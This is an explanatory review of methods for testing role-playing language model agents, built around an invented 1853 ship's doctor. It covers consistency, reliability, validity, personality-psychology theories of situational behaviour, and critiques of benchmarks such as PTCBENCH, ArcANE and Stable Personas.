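# Evaluating the reliability of role-playing language model agents across scenarios

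## What role-playing agents are and how they are tested

A role-playing agent is a chat model instructed to speak and act as a character, together with its prompt and any memory system. The character may come from a novel, history or the user's imagination. Developers create an agent by describing the character in the prompt, training the model further on dialogue in the character's voice, or both. Many add a store of past events that the agent can look up as it talks. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts personas by how specific they are: a type of person ("a mathematician"), an established figure, or a profile that grows out of one real user's data. A single agent can combine them, for example by playing Socrates as a tutor who adapts to one student over time.

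Playing a character can conflict with the helpfulness that developers train into ordinary assistants. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the more helpful a model is, the worse it plays the user's enemy.

Companion apps are the best-known use of role-playing agents. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, cite industry figures from May 2025 that put Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, at over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. Game studios use role-playing agents for the characters a player meets. In education and training, the agents serve as tutors or practice partners, so that a medical student can rehearse breaking bad news with a simulated patient. Researchers also use them in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects, which Lin (2025),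 in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls human simulation. An agent that slips out of character makes a game less enjoyable, but in a simulated study it produces wrong data about people.

### A ship's doctor

Take an invented character, Josiah Pell, doctor on an emigrant ship from Liverpool to Melbourne in 1853. His character profile is the text that tells the model who he is: history, traits, knowledge, relationships and way of speaking. It might read:

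> Josiah Pell, 51, is a ship's doctor. He has been cautious ever since he hurried an amputation as a young man and the patient, a boy of fifteen, died. He will not risk a patient to save time or lie to one about the danger. He knows the medicine of 1853 and nothing later. He owes his post to Captain Reeve, whom he respects and fears a little. He speaks in short, plain sentences and likes to ask a question before he gives an opinion.

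The scenario is the character's situation: the setting, the other participants, what they want, and the event he must respond to. In this example, the ship is in its ninth week at sea and a storm is coming. A young sailor, Daniel Moss, is in the sick bay with a fever. Captain Reeve is three sailors short and comes down to say he wants Moss on deck by nightfall.

The captain begins, "There's weather coming and I'm three men short. Dose the boy and send him up." A reply in character would be: "When did he last keep water down? No, sir. He stays below until the fever breaks. I'll look at him again at eight bells."

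The agent might instead answer: "I'm sorry to hear Daniel is unwell! This could be a viral infection. Paracetamol and plenty of fluids often help, but please consult a healthcare professional if his symptoms persist." This is sensible advice for a modern reader, but as a portrayal of Pell it fails on knowledge, because paracetamol did not yet exist, and on voice. It also refers the captain to a doctor, although Pell is one.

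### Consistency and generalisation

A run is one complete conversation in which one model plays one character in one scenario. Consistency means keeping to the character's stated traits, knowledge and values within a run and across runs and scenarios, except where the story requires them to change.

That allowance makes consistency harder to judge than the paracetamol reply suggests. Suppose Pell answers, "Very well, Captain. He'll be on deck within the hour." The reply fits his voice and period, but it abandons the value that defines him. If the captain had first explained that the ship would sink with three hundred people aboard unless he had one more man at the pumps, though, a cautious doctor might well give way, and a test would be wrong to mark him down for it.

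Published tests often use the word "consistency" more narrowly. *CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language test, uses it only for whether a reply contradicts the agent's own earlier turns, and measures fit with the character's knowledge, behaviour and speech separately. A Pell who gives in at once and stays obliging to the end would do well on this consistency measure.

Generalisation means maintaining performance with characters, users, languages or scenarios unlike those in the agent's training and tuning. Testing it requires held-out material, which the developers have used for neither. Tu and colleagues split their data into training and test portions by example, and one conversation yields several examples. The training portion may therefore include the test characters, and even other lines from the same scene. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *RoleLLM*, also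 tested their models on roles absent from training, which gives much better evidence about new characters.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability can describe an agent or its test score. A reliable agent behaves as intended across the scenarios it was designed for. A reliable score would hold up if the testers repeated the test with other scenarios of the same kind. Suppose an agent stays in character in 11 of 20 scenarios, and the testers then write 20 more and get 11 again. The repeated result suggests that the score is reliable, but it also shows that the agent is unreliable, because it broke character in nearly half the scenarios.

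The idea of reliability comes from educational testing. Livingston's *Test Reliability* (2018) defines it as consistency across occasions, editions of the test, or raters. Lee and Harris's *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2025) describes it more generally as consistency over replications of the measurement procedure, and stresses that no definition of a replication is correct for every purpose. The tester has to decide which conditions may vary based on what the scores are for. A facet is a condition of the test that could have been different, such as the scenario, the character, the person or program that plays the captain, or the judge.

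Running the fever scene fifty times shows how much the score varies with chance in the model's choice of words. Because the scenario never changes, the results give no information about a scene with a dying passenger or a drunken mate. Lee and Harris describe the same mistake of generalizing beyond what was tested in exams. An investigator wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day, but computes a standard coefficient from a single sitting. The calculation leaves out variation between days, so it probably overstates reliability. This mistake is easy to make with language models because repeated answers are nearly identical at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Lin notes that this setting may be the least like ordinary use.

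Validity is distinct from reliability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls a language model benchmark valid if it measures what its makers intend it to measure. Reliability limits validity because the correlation between a test and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability coefficient. In Lin's example, a coefficient of 0.40 limits the observable correlation to about 0.63.

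A highly reliable test can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark can reproduce its scores while covering too little of its subject. Twenty scenarios that all test Pell's period vocabulary would give a consistent score but leave his caution untested. A convincing portrayal of Pell also doesn't show that the agent is a competent doctor. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) measures role embodiment separately from expert reasoning, instruction following and unsupported detail, a distinction that anyone building a medical training tool would need.

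### The main test formats

The simplest test gives the character a personality questionnaire, with items such as "I am careful" that Pell rates from 1 to 5. *InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) identified two problems with this. The instruction to pick a number conflicts with the instruction to stay in role, and the number may contradict how the character otherwise talks. For example, Zhong Li, an elegant figure from the game *Genshin Impact*, picks "strongly disagree" for valuing artistic experiences, but speaks warmly about art when asked the same thing as an open question. *InCharacter* therefore turned questionnaire items into interview questions, asked each one in a fresh conversation, and had another language model rate the answers. Across 32 characters and 14 questionnaires, the measured personalities matched people's view of the characters in up to 80.7 per cent of cases.

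An interview records only what a character says about himself, and Pell could describe his caution well and then send the boy on deck. *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots' questionnaire answers with users' impressions of them. The study built 500 chatbots with distinct personalities for jobs such as travel planning and social support, and gave each one three personality questionnaires. It then had 500 people each carry out a task with one chatbot and rate its personality. The average correlation among the three questionnaires was 0.85, but their correlation with the users' ratings was 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.5 for every other trait. Some of that difference may be noise, since only one person rated each chatbot. However, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a similar problem using behavioural tasks instead of human raters. Links that psychologists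 find in people, such as the one between self-regulation and lower risk-taking, were weak or absent in the models.

RoleBench, which Wang, Peng and colleagues released with *RoleLLM* in October 2023, tests agents with single questions, mixing ones about a character's life with everyday instructions. In one item, Hannibal Lecter has to count the fruit in a list, and the reference answer begins "Three, my dear." The main automatic score, Rouge-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that a reply shares, in order, with a reference answer. A reply can therefore score highly even if it reverses the reference's meaning. If the reference is "I will not send him up tonight" and the agent replies "I will send him up tonight", all six of its words match six of the reference's seven, and the usual formula (the harmonic mean of 6/6 and 6/7) gives about 0.92 out of 1. The references also came from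 OpenAI's GPT models, so a high score partly reflects how much an agent sounds like GPT playing the character. The team also included comparisons by GPT-4 and human raters.

CharacterEval, from January 2024, gives the agent the profile *P* and the context *C*ₙ, the conversation so far in a fixed dialogue, and has it write the next reply *r*ₙ. The dialogues come from Chinese novels and scripts, and the measures cover conversational skill, consistency with the character, attractiveness to the user, and a personality questionnaire. Every model continues the same dialogues, which makes comparison fair. But the original author wrote the earlier replies in *C*ₙ, so the test doesn't show how a model would carry on after a mistake of its own.

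Some tests let the agent converse freely instead of following a script. For *CharacterGLM* (2023), ten annotators each invented two characters and talked with 11 models for at least 20 turns. This is slow, and later tests replace the human with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person talking to the agent. *Pingpong* (Gusev, 2024) combines a simulated user with an LLM judge, a language model that scores the transcript against written criteria. *CPO* (2025) runs each pair of models through 50 simulated conversations of 15 turns and compares them on dialogue rather than isolated replies. In free conversation, an agent's mistakes can affect later turns, but no two models face quite the same test because each reply alters what the partner says next.

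These formats did not replace one another in order, since the free conversations of *CharacterGLM* came two months before CharacterEval's fixed ones. More recent tests have changed the content of the scene as much as the format. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) objected that most benchmarks revolved around the character's background and reduced conversation to isolated questions, so in *RMTBench* they built multi-turn dialogues around what the user wants. CoSER, also from 2025, places several characters from a novel in one scene. *ArcANE* (2026) tests whether the agent fits the character's current phase in the story. For example, the character Pell should reason differently before and after the fatal amputation. The agent still gives a single response to a single question. An LLM judge compares the action and reasoning with a reference for each phase, then rates the whole path across phases.

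The older tests are still used. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on CoSER, CharacterEval and CharacterBench (another benchmark of individual replies), and describes all three as widely used.

The choice of test can change which model ranks first. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on the same 211 characters in two formats, with GPT-4o as the judge in both. On PersonaGym, which asks single questions, OLMo-3.1-32B came first with 4.68 and DeepSeek-v3.2 came fourth with 4.54. On CoSER, which uses 18-turn scenes, DeepSeek-v3.2 came first with 40.36 and OLMo-3.1-32B came fourth with 23.55. Conversation length may not fully explain the change in ranking, because the PersonaGym scores are close and the two tests use different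 criteria. Still, a developer who chose the PersonaGym winner for a long-running companion would have picked the model that ranked fourth of five on CoSER, which resembles that use more closely.

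## Deciding what should stay the same when the scene changes

Josiah Pell may be curt with the captain, gentle with a frightened passenger and silent when the first mate questions his competence. Before writing scenarios, the tester has to decide which changes in behaviour count as failures, because requiring the same manner in all three scenes would penalise a good portrayal, while accepting any manner would never reveal a fault. Personality psychologists have long debated a similar question about people.

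### Stable patterns of variation in people

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists expected personality to show up as a stable rank order among people. If Ann is friendlier than Ben at a party, she should also be friendlier at work. The correlations between situations were low but above zero, so many researchers averaged each person's behaviour over many situations. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that averaging discards part of personality, because people also have stable if-then patterns, such as doing X when A happens but Y when B happens.

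Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression in five situations: a peer teased or threatened the child, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult praised the child, gave a warning or imposed a time out. The researchers converted each child's rate of a behaviour in each situation, *x*, to a standard score:

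*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* is the average for all the children in that situation and *s* is the standard deviation. The conversion removes the effect that a situation has on everyone. If most children become aggressive when teased, a child who reacts in the usual way scores about 0. The researchers then split the occasions into two sets, calculated each child's five scores in each set, and correlated the two profiles.

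These correlations averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. They would average zero if the remaining variation were only noise. One child was far more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly. The correlations are moderate at best, though, so a test shouldn't require a character to follow his pattern every time.

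These patterns may also explain why people seem consistent to themselves and others. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students' conscientiousness. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their if-then profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5. In Mendoza-Denton and Mischel's experiments in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, people used someone's if-then pattern to infer that person's motives and traits. A player probably gets to know Pell in the same way, by noticing who makes him open up or go quiet.

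*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, such as how extraverted someone is acting right now. Fleeson followed people through two to three weeks of everyday life. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable. How much each person varied was also stable. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites later estimates that only 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in such states comes from differences between people, across the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

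The two theories suggest different checks. On Fleeson's view, one talkative evening doesn't count against a reserved character, and the tester should look at the average and spread over many scenes. Mischel and Shoda would also ask which scenes made him talkative. Suppose a tester rates how freely Pell talks about himself, from 1 to 5, in four scenes:

| Scene | Intended | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
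|---|---|---|---|---|
| The captain makes small talk at dinner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| A frightened patient asks if he has ever lost anyone | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| The first mate questions his competence | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| An old friend asks about the amputation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |

Agent B matches the intended average and spread, but its Pell confides most in the people Pell should confide in least, and its correlation with the intended pattern is −1. Agent C has the least accurate average but a correlation of 0.97. Agent A never varies, so its correlation is undefined.

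A high correlation could still reflect how anyone would behave in those scenes, since most people say more to a friend than to an accuser. The camp researchers corrected for this by subtracting the group average. A tester can run several other characters through the same scenes and subtract the average in the same way.

### Sorting a character's behaviour

A tester can turn these ideas into a specification by going through the character profile and sorting each behaviour into one of three categories:

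- **Fixed** behaviour holds throughout the story that the agent will play. It usually includes facts about the character, core values and the limits of his knowledge.
- **Conditional** behaviour depends on the present situation and reverts when the situation passes. Mood and openness belong here.
- **Developing** behaviour changes because of events in the plot and stays changed, as loyalties and beliefs do.

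In psychology, *Integrating Personality Structure, Personality Process, and Personality Development* (Baumert, Schmitt and colleagues) makes a related distinction between the structure of personality, its moment-to-moment processes and its development, and argues for studying the three together.

To sort a behaviour, the tester asks what could change it and whether it would change back. Each conditional behaviour then needs an if-then rule. Mischel and Shoda recommend defining the "if" by psychological features, such as criticism or lack of attention, which can occur in many places. Earlier studies had defined situations as places and activities, such as dining halls or woodworking, but findings about a dining hall may not apply anywhere else. For Pell, "a superior asks him to risk a patient" is therefore a better condition than "in the sick bay", because it could happen in the sick bay,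 on deck or by letter.

Each developing behaviour needs the event that changes it, with a description of the character before and after. Each fixed behaviour needs an example of a violation and any permitted exception. For Pell, with one plot event added, the result might be:

| Behaviour | Category | Rule | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Fixed | Knows the medicine of 1853 and nothing later | Recommends paracetamol |
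| Caution | Fixed | Won't risk a patient to save time; may do so to save the ship | Sends Moss up because the captain is impatient |
| Honesty | Fixed | Doesn't lie to patients about danger | Promises a dying man that he will recover |
| Deference to Reeve | Conditional | Defers on running the ship; refuses, politely, if an order endangers a patient | Obeys both kinds of order, or argues about the sails |
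| Openness | Conditional | Talks about himself to calm a patient; goes quiet if someone questions his skill | Tells the hostile mate about the amputation |
| Trust in Reeve | Developing | Takes the captain's word until he learns that Reeve hid a case of typhus; checks it afterwards | Is suspicious too early, or trusts him as before |

Pell's caution is fixed, but the action it leads to is not, which is why there is an exception for saving the ship. The categories depend on how much of the character's life the product covers. Pell's caution is fixed on this voyage, but in a game that began in his youth it would be developing, because the fatal amputation caused it. His knowledge falls into two categories, because the medicine of 1853 is a fixed limit while what he knows about the typhus case changes with the plot.

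It helps if two people sort the behaviours separately, because their disagreements show where the profile is vague. They should settle any disagreements before the first run, because afterwards it is too easy to excuse a bad reply as a passing mood.

The profile will also leave things out, and models fill the gaps. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. When a persona didn't specify a characteristic, the models tended to come across as happy, conscientious, agreeable and open. They also filled gaps with stereotypes. Qwen-2.5 32B, a representative model, came across as more introverted when playing an economist and as extraverted in every other occupation. If Pell's profile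 doesn't mention his temper, he may therefore turn out cheerful. If that would spoil the character, his temper needs a line in the profile and a row in the table.

Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with normalised entropy, which is 0 when every response gets the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly spread. With two possible labels, a persona that seems happy in nine responses out of ten scores 0.47. The models were most consistent in surveys, essays and posts. In chat, they were not statistically significantly more consistent in expressing the characteristics in their personas than in expressing other characteristics. Consistency in a survey is therefore weak evidence that a model will be consistent in conversation.

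But part of the chat result comes from the scoring. Reusens and colleagues scored neutral responses as if the model had picked a label at random. A left-wing persona that discusses its taste in music without mentioning politics would therefore lose marks, even though it has contradicted nothing. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring each behaviour in the table only in scenes that call for it.

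### How far a change of scene moves questionnaire scores

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's apparent personality changes with its circumstances. They gave each model a standard personality questionnaire, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which scores each trait from 12 to 60. They repeated the questionnaire after telling the model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as marriage or unemployment. The study collected 39,240 personality records from four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, which add their own prompts and control steps around a model.

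Divorce and unemployment produced the largest shifts in most models. After divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Negative events raised neuroticism by more than 14 points in Claude Sonnet 4 and by up to 17.9 in GPT-OSS-120b. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, and by 16 to 18 after unemployment and graduation. It started at about 46 to 50, so the largest falls took it to roughly 30 or below, under the scale's midpoint of 36.

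The CAMEL and AutoGen frameworks both ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the six places, the model's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points when it ran alone, 4 to 6 in CAMEL and nearly 20 in AutoGen. The software around a model can apparently matter more than the model, so testers should evaluate the complete agent that people will use.

Yu and colleagues also compared the models with people and concluded that life events change the models far more, often by a factor of ten or more. Their tables don't support this conclusion.

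One problem is the units. The summary table for life events is labelled as average regression coefficients, but most of its entries match the average sizes of standardised effects in a more detailed table. A standardised effect is:

*d* = (score after − score before) / *σ*

In studies of people, the standard deviation *σ* mostly reflects differences between individuals. A model that takes the same questionnaire repeatedly at a low temperature gives almost the same answers each time, so its *σ* can be tiny. A fall of 8 points gives an effect of −1 if *σ* is 8, but −16 if *σ* is 0.5. This is probably why Gemini 2.0 Flash had an effect of −18.5 for extraversion after divorce, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −33.4 to −3.7.

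More seriously, each of Claude Sonnet 4's effects in the detailed table equals the human effect multiplied by a constant for that trait, apart from rounding. The constant is 1.3 for openness and agreeableness, 1.4 for conscientiousness, and 1.5 for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-OSS-120b's effects follow the same pattern with larger constants. Independent measurements would not be this proportional, so these columns can't show how either model compares with people. The results for places have a similar fault. Claude's extraversion coefficient is about 1.45 times Gemini's in every place, and GPT-OSS-120b's is 1.6 times Gemini's.

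The paper's text and tables also disagree. The text reports that Claude's neuroticism rose sharply after negative events, while the table shows small falls. The text also describes increases of up to 10 points in Gemini's openness and extraversion in places such as vehicles and campuses, but the corresponding coefficients are all negative and smaller than 0.2 in magnitude. The point changes above come from the text, so they are best treated as rough.

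The procedure also makes the shifts harder to interpret. The second prompt tells the model to immerse itself in the situation and says that its circumstances might influence its reactions, which encourages it to answer differently. But the prompt also shows the model its earlier scores and some earlier answers, which encourages it to repeat them. If repeated runs didn't agree closely enough, the researchers ran them again, which removes some of the instability that the benchmark is supposed to detect. The places are also the kind of situation that Mischel and Shoda advised against. "At a bar" could mean celebrating with a friend or facing a stranger who wants a fight.

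Even with better numbers, the test would record only a model's self-reports, and Zou and colleagues found that chatbots' questionnaire answers match users' impressions poorly. People's answers are more informative. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which questionnaire scores generally predicted people's overall behaviour, even though each person's behaviour varied a lot from moment to moment. The four models are also dated, as the newest, GPT-OSS-120b, came out in August 2025.

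In another *PTCBENCH* experiment, closer to role-play, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini explicit trait levels before the questionnaire. In the divorce scenario, neuroticism rose by 6.2 points from a low starting level and by 3.6 from a medium one, and fell by 2.7 from a high one. These changes are all smaller than the 11.6-point change without a profile, which suggests that a clear profile may make an agent more stable. But the low setting started at 13.5 and the high one at 55.1, close to the ends of the scale, where scores have room to move in only one direction.

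### Testing change over a plot

A questionnaire given before and after an event can show that a character changed, but not whether he changed in the right way. When behaviour is supposed to develop, the tester needs a description of how the character should respond at each stage. *ArcANE* builds such descriptions from 19 novels, using language models to extract character arcs that each divide one psychological change into phases. In one arc, Harry Potter goes from punishing wrongdoers in the first book to forgiving them in the fifth.

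In the benchmark, the character then answers the same question about the same situation at every phase. In one example, a former bully gets in touch ten years later to ask for help. In the reference answers, Harry refuses in an early phase, hesitates in a middle one and accepts in a late one. Some situations come directly from the novel, some are new but set in its world, and others are set outside it.

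An LLM judge scores each response from 1 to 100 on three measures:

- **Action phase-fidelity** compares what the character does with the reference action.
- **Reasoning phase-fidelity** compares his reasons with the reference reasons, including what triggered the response, how he sees the situation and what he wants.
- **Reasoning–action entailment** asks whether the reference reasoning would lead to the action that the agent chose.

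Suppose a patient needs an operation and the older Pell should wait because he remembers the boy who died. An agent that makes him wait because he wants his dinner has chosen the right action for the wrong reason.

For a fourth measure, **phase trajectory fidelity**, the judge rates the responses from all the phases together on the direction of change, the shape of the path and their alignment with the references. An agent that plays the older Pell at every age might get partial credit in each phase, but its trajectory would be flat.

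The main experiment used five novels, 25 characters and 1,754 sets of questions, and compared six ways of telling a model about the story so far. Giving the model the character's arc up to the current chapter worked best for all six models tested, by 2.2 to 8.4 points over the next best method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.4 with the arc, 57.7 with the best alternative and 52.4 with only the character's identity and the chapter. The arc added only 0.5 points to its score in scenes from the novel, where the model could use retrieved passages instead, but 5.2 points in new situations within the novel's world and 7.7 points in situations outside that world.

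These gains may be inflated, because the same automated pipeline produced the arcs and the reference answers, so a model that receives the arc also receives something close to the answer. Human annotators accepted 205 of the 223 arcs they checked for the evaluation, so the arcs are reasonable interpretations, but other readers could defend different ones.

The details of the arc mattered less than its accuracy. An arc from another character in the same novel gave no benefit in two of the three models tested. A note listing only the name of each changing trait and the character's current phase worked nearly as well as the full arc in two of the three models, though it was about 40 times shorter. A developer could try adding a line to Pell's prompt such as "Trust in Captain Reeve: broken, since the typhus case".

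Two other results show why the trajectory needs its own score. When the researchers put responses in the wrong order, the trajectory score fell by 8.8 to 23.0 points for a model they had trained on character arcs, but by only 1.3 to 6.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's answers may have differed too little between phases for the order to matter much. When the researchers trained a model further with the three per-phase measures as its reward, those measures rose by about 9 points under each of three judges. But the trajectory score rose by 5.7 under one judge and fell by 5.0 and 5.8 under the other two.

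### Comparing what an agent states with what it does

A tester could ask the agent directly about each row of the table, for example, whether Pell would ever risk a patient to save time. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such answers predict behaviour. It uses the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending more indicates more trust.

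A "belief" in this study is the model's prediction about how the people it plays will behave, such as whether older people will send more. The researchers asked the model to rank groups by how much they would trust or send. They then had it play 50 personas and compared the predicted order with the actual one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Across nine attributes, such as age and education, the median correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the form of the question. When the researchers explained the game before asking about trust, the median fell from 0.80 to 0.40 in two of the three models and barely changed in the third. These figures are rough because some attributes have very few levels. US citizenship, for example, has only two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

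Adding a model's own stated beliefs to the role-playing prompt had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 0.50 to 0.80 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.40 to 1.00, but Gemma 2 27B dropped from 0.40 to about 0. When the researchers inserted slightly altered beliefs, the correlation between those beliefs and the model's behaviour was 0.30 at best. This matters for role-play because character profiles often call for behaviour that the model wouldn't predict by default.

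The researchers also had models predict what a single persona would send in later rounds to a partner who always returned the same amount. In most cases, accuracy fell as the models predicted further ahead, up to six rounds.

All three models date from 2024 and answered without the extended reasoning of later models. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that such reasoning might close some of the gap, so the mismatch may differ in size in a current agent. The comparison is still worth making, and a tester can do it by interviewing Pell about his caution and then running the fever scene. If he fails both, the profile may be unclear. If he fails only the scene, the model has the information but isn't using it, so a longer description of his caution may not help.

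### When a persona should stay fixed

Some developers want a persona that never changes. Yu and colleagues argue that users trust an agent more when they can predict it, and they recommend explicit limits on how much its traits can change. A fixed persona also matters when the agent is used as a measuring instrument. For example, if medical students take an exam with a simulated patient, two students' marks aren't comparable if the patient is more forthcoming with one of them when both ask the same questions in the same way.

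The opposing view is that a character who never changes isn't believable. *ArcANE* makes this argument about plot. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes it about the immediate situation, and warns that an agent can look consistent while responding badly to what is happening. Wei, Li and colleagues examined two small language models and found that the internal units associated with a trait differed between conversation topics, sometimes about as much as between two different traits. Their method, which adjusts those units to suit the topic, scored 9.26 out of 10 on their own benchmark for expressing the intended personality, against 9.09 for a similar method that ignores the topic. The gain is small, and a topic is not a situation in Mischel and Shoda's sense, so the experiment gives little guidance about how Pell should treat an angry captain.

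Much of this disagreement disappears once the tester sorts the behaviours, because the two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of behaviour. The simulated patient in the exam needs fixed facts and the same if-then rules for every student, but it should still become upset if a student breaks bad news clumsily. A game character also needs behaviour that develops over the story, since players will notice if a betrayal has no effect on him, but his knowledge of medicine should still stop at 1853 in every chapter.

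Deciding what should stay the same is harder for companion apps. Reusens and colleagues note that variability can be welcome in creative tasks and a drawback where users need reliable behaviour, and a companion may have to serve both purposes. A user may want the companion to grow closer over months of conversation and still be upset if its manner suddenly changes. The developer has to decide which shared experiences may change the companion. The tester can then treat any other lasting change as a failure, including the gradual drift that can occur in long conversations.

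## Why one test scenario can mislead

Repeating the fever scene shows how well a model plays that scene, but not how it would play the rest of the voyage. This limitation matters more when scores vary widely between scenarios, and the results of two recent studies seem to conflict on how much they vary. The persona accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in scores in one study and less than a twentieth in the other.

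### One task and very different personas

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model keeps to a persona from one conversation to the next. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, played adults with a high, moderate or low level of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and also answered without a persona as a control. Each persona came in three wordings with the same meaning.

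Every run used the same task, in which the model described a typical workday from start to finish and then filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three LLM judges completed the observer's version of the questionnaire from the description, without seeing the persona. With 50 runs for each combination, the experiment produced 3,473 descriptions. The models' self-reports averaged 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one, while the judges' ratings averaged 0.4, 15.6 and 20.0. On a sample of 20 descriptions, the judges' ratings closely matched those of five psychologists.

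The researchers then divided the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, among its sources:

| Source | Self-reports | Judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Prompt wording | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Remainder, including differences between runs | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The averages for individual models differ more than these figures suggest. The judges gave Claude's moderate persona an average of 10.0 and GPT 5.1's an average of 18.6, almost the same as Claude's high persona at 18.8. The analysis allows each model only one upward or downward shift across all personas, so if a model exaggerates one persona and underplays another, the difference is counted in the remainder.

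In a second experiment, the models talked about their workday for 18 turns with a neutral partner, a language model instructed to ask simple follow-up questions and offer no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the models repeated the questionnaire and the judges rated the conversation so far. The high persona's self-reports barely changed, from 28.2 to 28.4, while the judges' ratings of it fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The moderate persona's self-reports stayed at 16.8, while the judges' ratings fell from 13.2 to 10.8. A tester who relied on questionnaires would have missed these declines. The judges' ratings fell most for GPT 5.1's high persona, by 5.5 points, and by only 1.6 points for Claude's.

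Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may not have faded. The conversation may have drifted to topics where symptoms were less likely to come up, the bland partner may have given the model little to react to, or the judges may treat long transcripts differently. Agreement among the judges also fell as the conversations grew longer, from a coefficient of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

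The second experiment also shows that a small share of variance can hide a practical problem. The high persona's rated strength fell by a fifth, yet the turn accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variance in the judges' ratings. That share was small because the gaps between personas were much larger than the decline, and the low persona's rating had almost no room to fall.

### Many scenarios and one profession

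In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) varied the scenario as well as the persona. They used situational judgement tests, a format from job selection in which a candidate reads about a realistic problem and picks a response. Experts wrote 20 police scenarios, and a language model produced variants by changing features such as urgency, threat and ambiguity. Each scenario offered six reasonable responses, one for each trait in the HEXACO model of personality: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

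The personas were invented police officers. A language model wrote their profiles from demographic details, summaries of police memoirs and eight archetypes, such as the authoritarian "Tough Cop" and the obliging "Nice Cop". Each persona answered each scenario five times, and the researchers kept the most common answer for each of the 150,000 pairs of persona and scenario. The scenario accounted for 38.9 per cent of the variance in the answers and the persona for 3.75 per cent. The remaining 57.3 per cent was not attributed to any source.

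The officers behaved differently from one another, even though persona's share was small. Officer Wong, a Tough Cop, chose the conscientious response in 40 per cent of cases and the agreeable one in 7 per cent. Officer Hagedorn, a Nice Cop, chose the conscientious response in 8 per cent and the agreeable one in 27 per cent.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The share of variance that personas explain depends on what else varied and by how much, so these studies don't show that personas matter 25 times as much in one kind of test as in the other.

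Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues chose personas that lay far apart on the trait they measured. The high persona's prompt lists symptoms that an ADHD questionnaire is designed to detect, such as losing focus and interrupting people. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, persona would have explained roughly 30 per cent of the variance in the judges' ratings, instead of 89.5 per cent, if they had tested only the moderate and high personas. Yost and colleagues' personas differed in many ways, but all were police officers, and most would probably agree about what to do in an emergency.

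The outcomes also differ in how much noise they contain, because a total over 12 related questions averages out some of the noise in each answer, unlike a single choice among six responses. Yost and colleagues also coded the six responses from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order of trait, and they appear to have treated these codes as quantities when calculating variance. On that scale, agreeableness is one step from conscientiousness and five from openness, so a different order could have produced different percentages.

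The studies also differed in model size, with *Stable Personas* using large commercial and open models, while Yost and colleagues worked mainly with small ones, especially the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Small models may maintain a persona less consistently.

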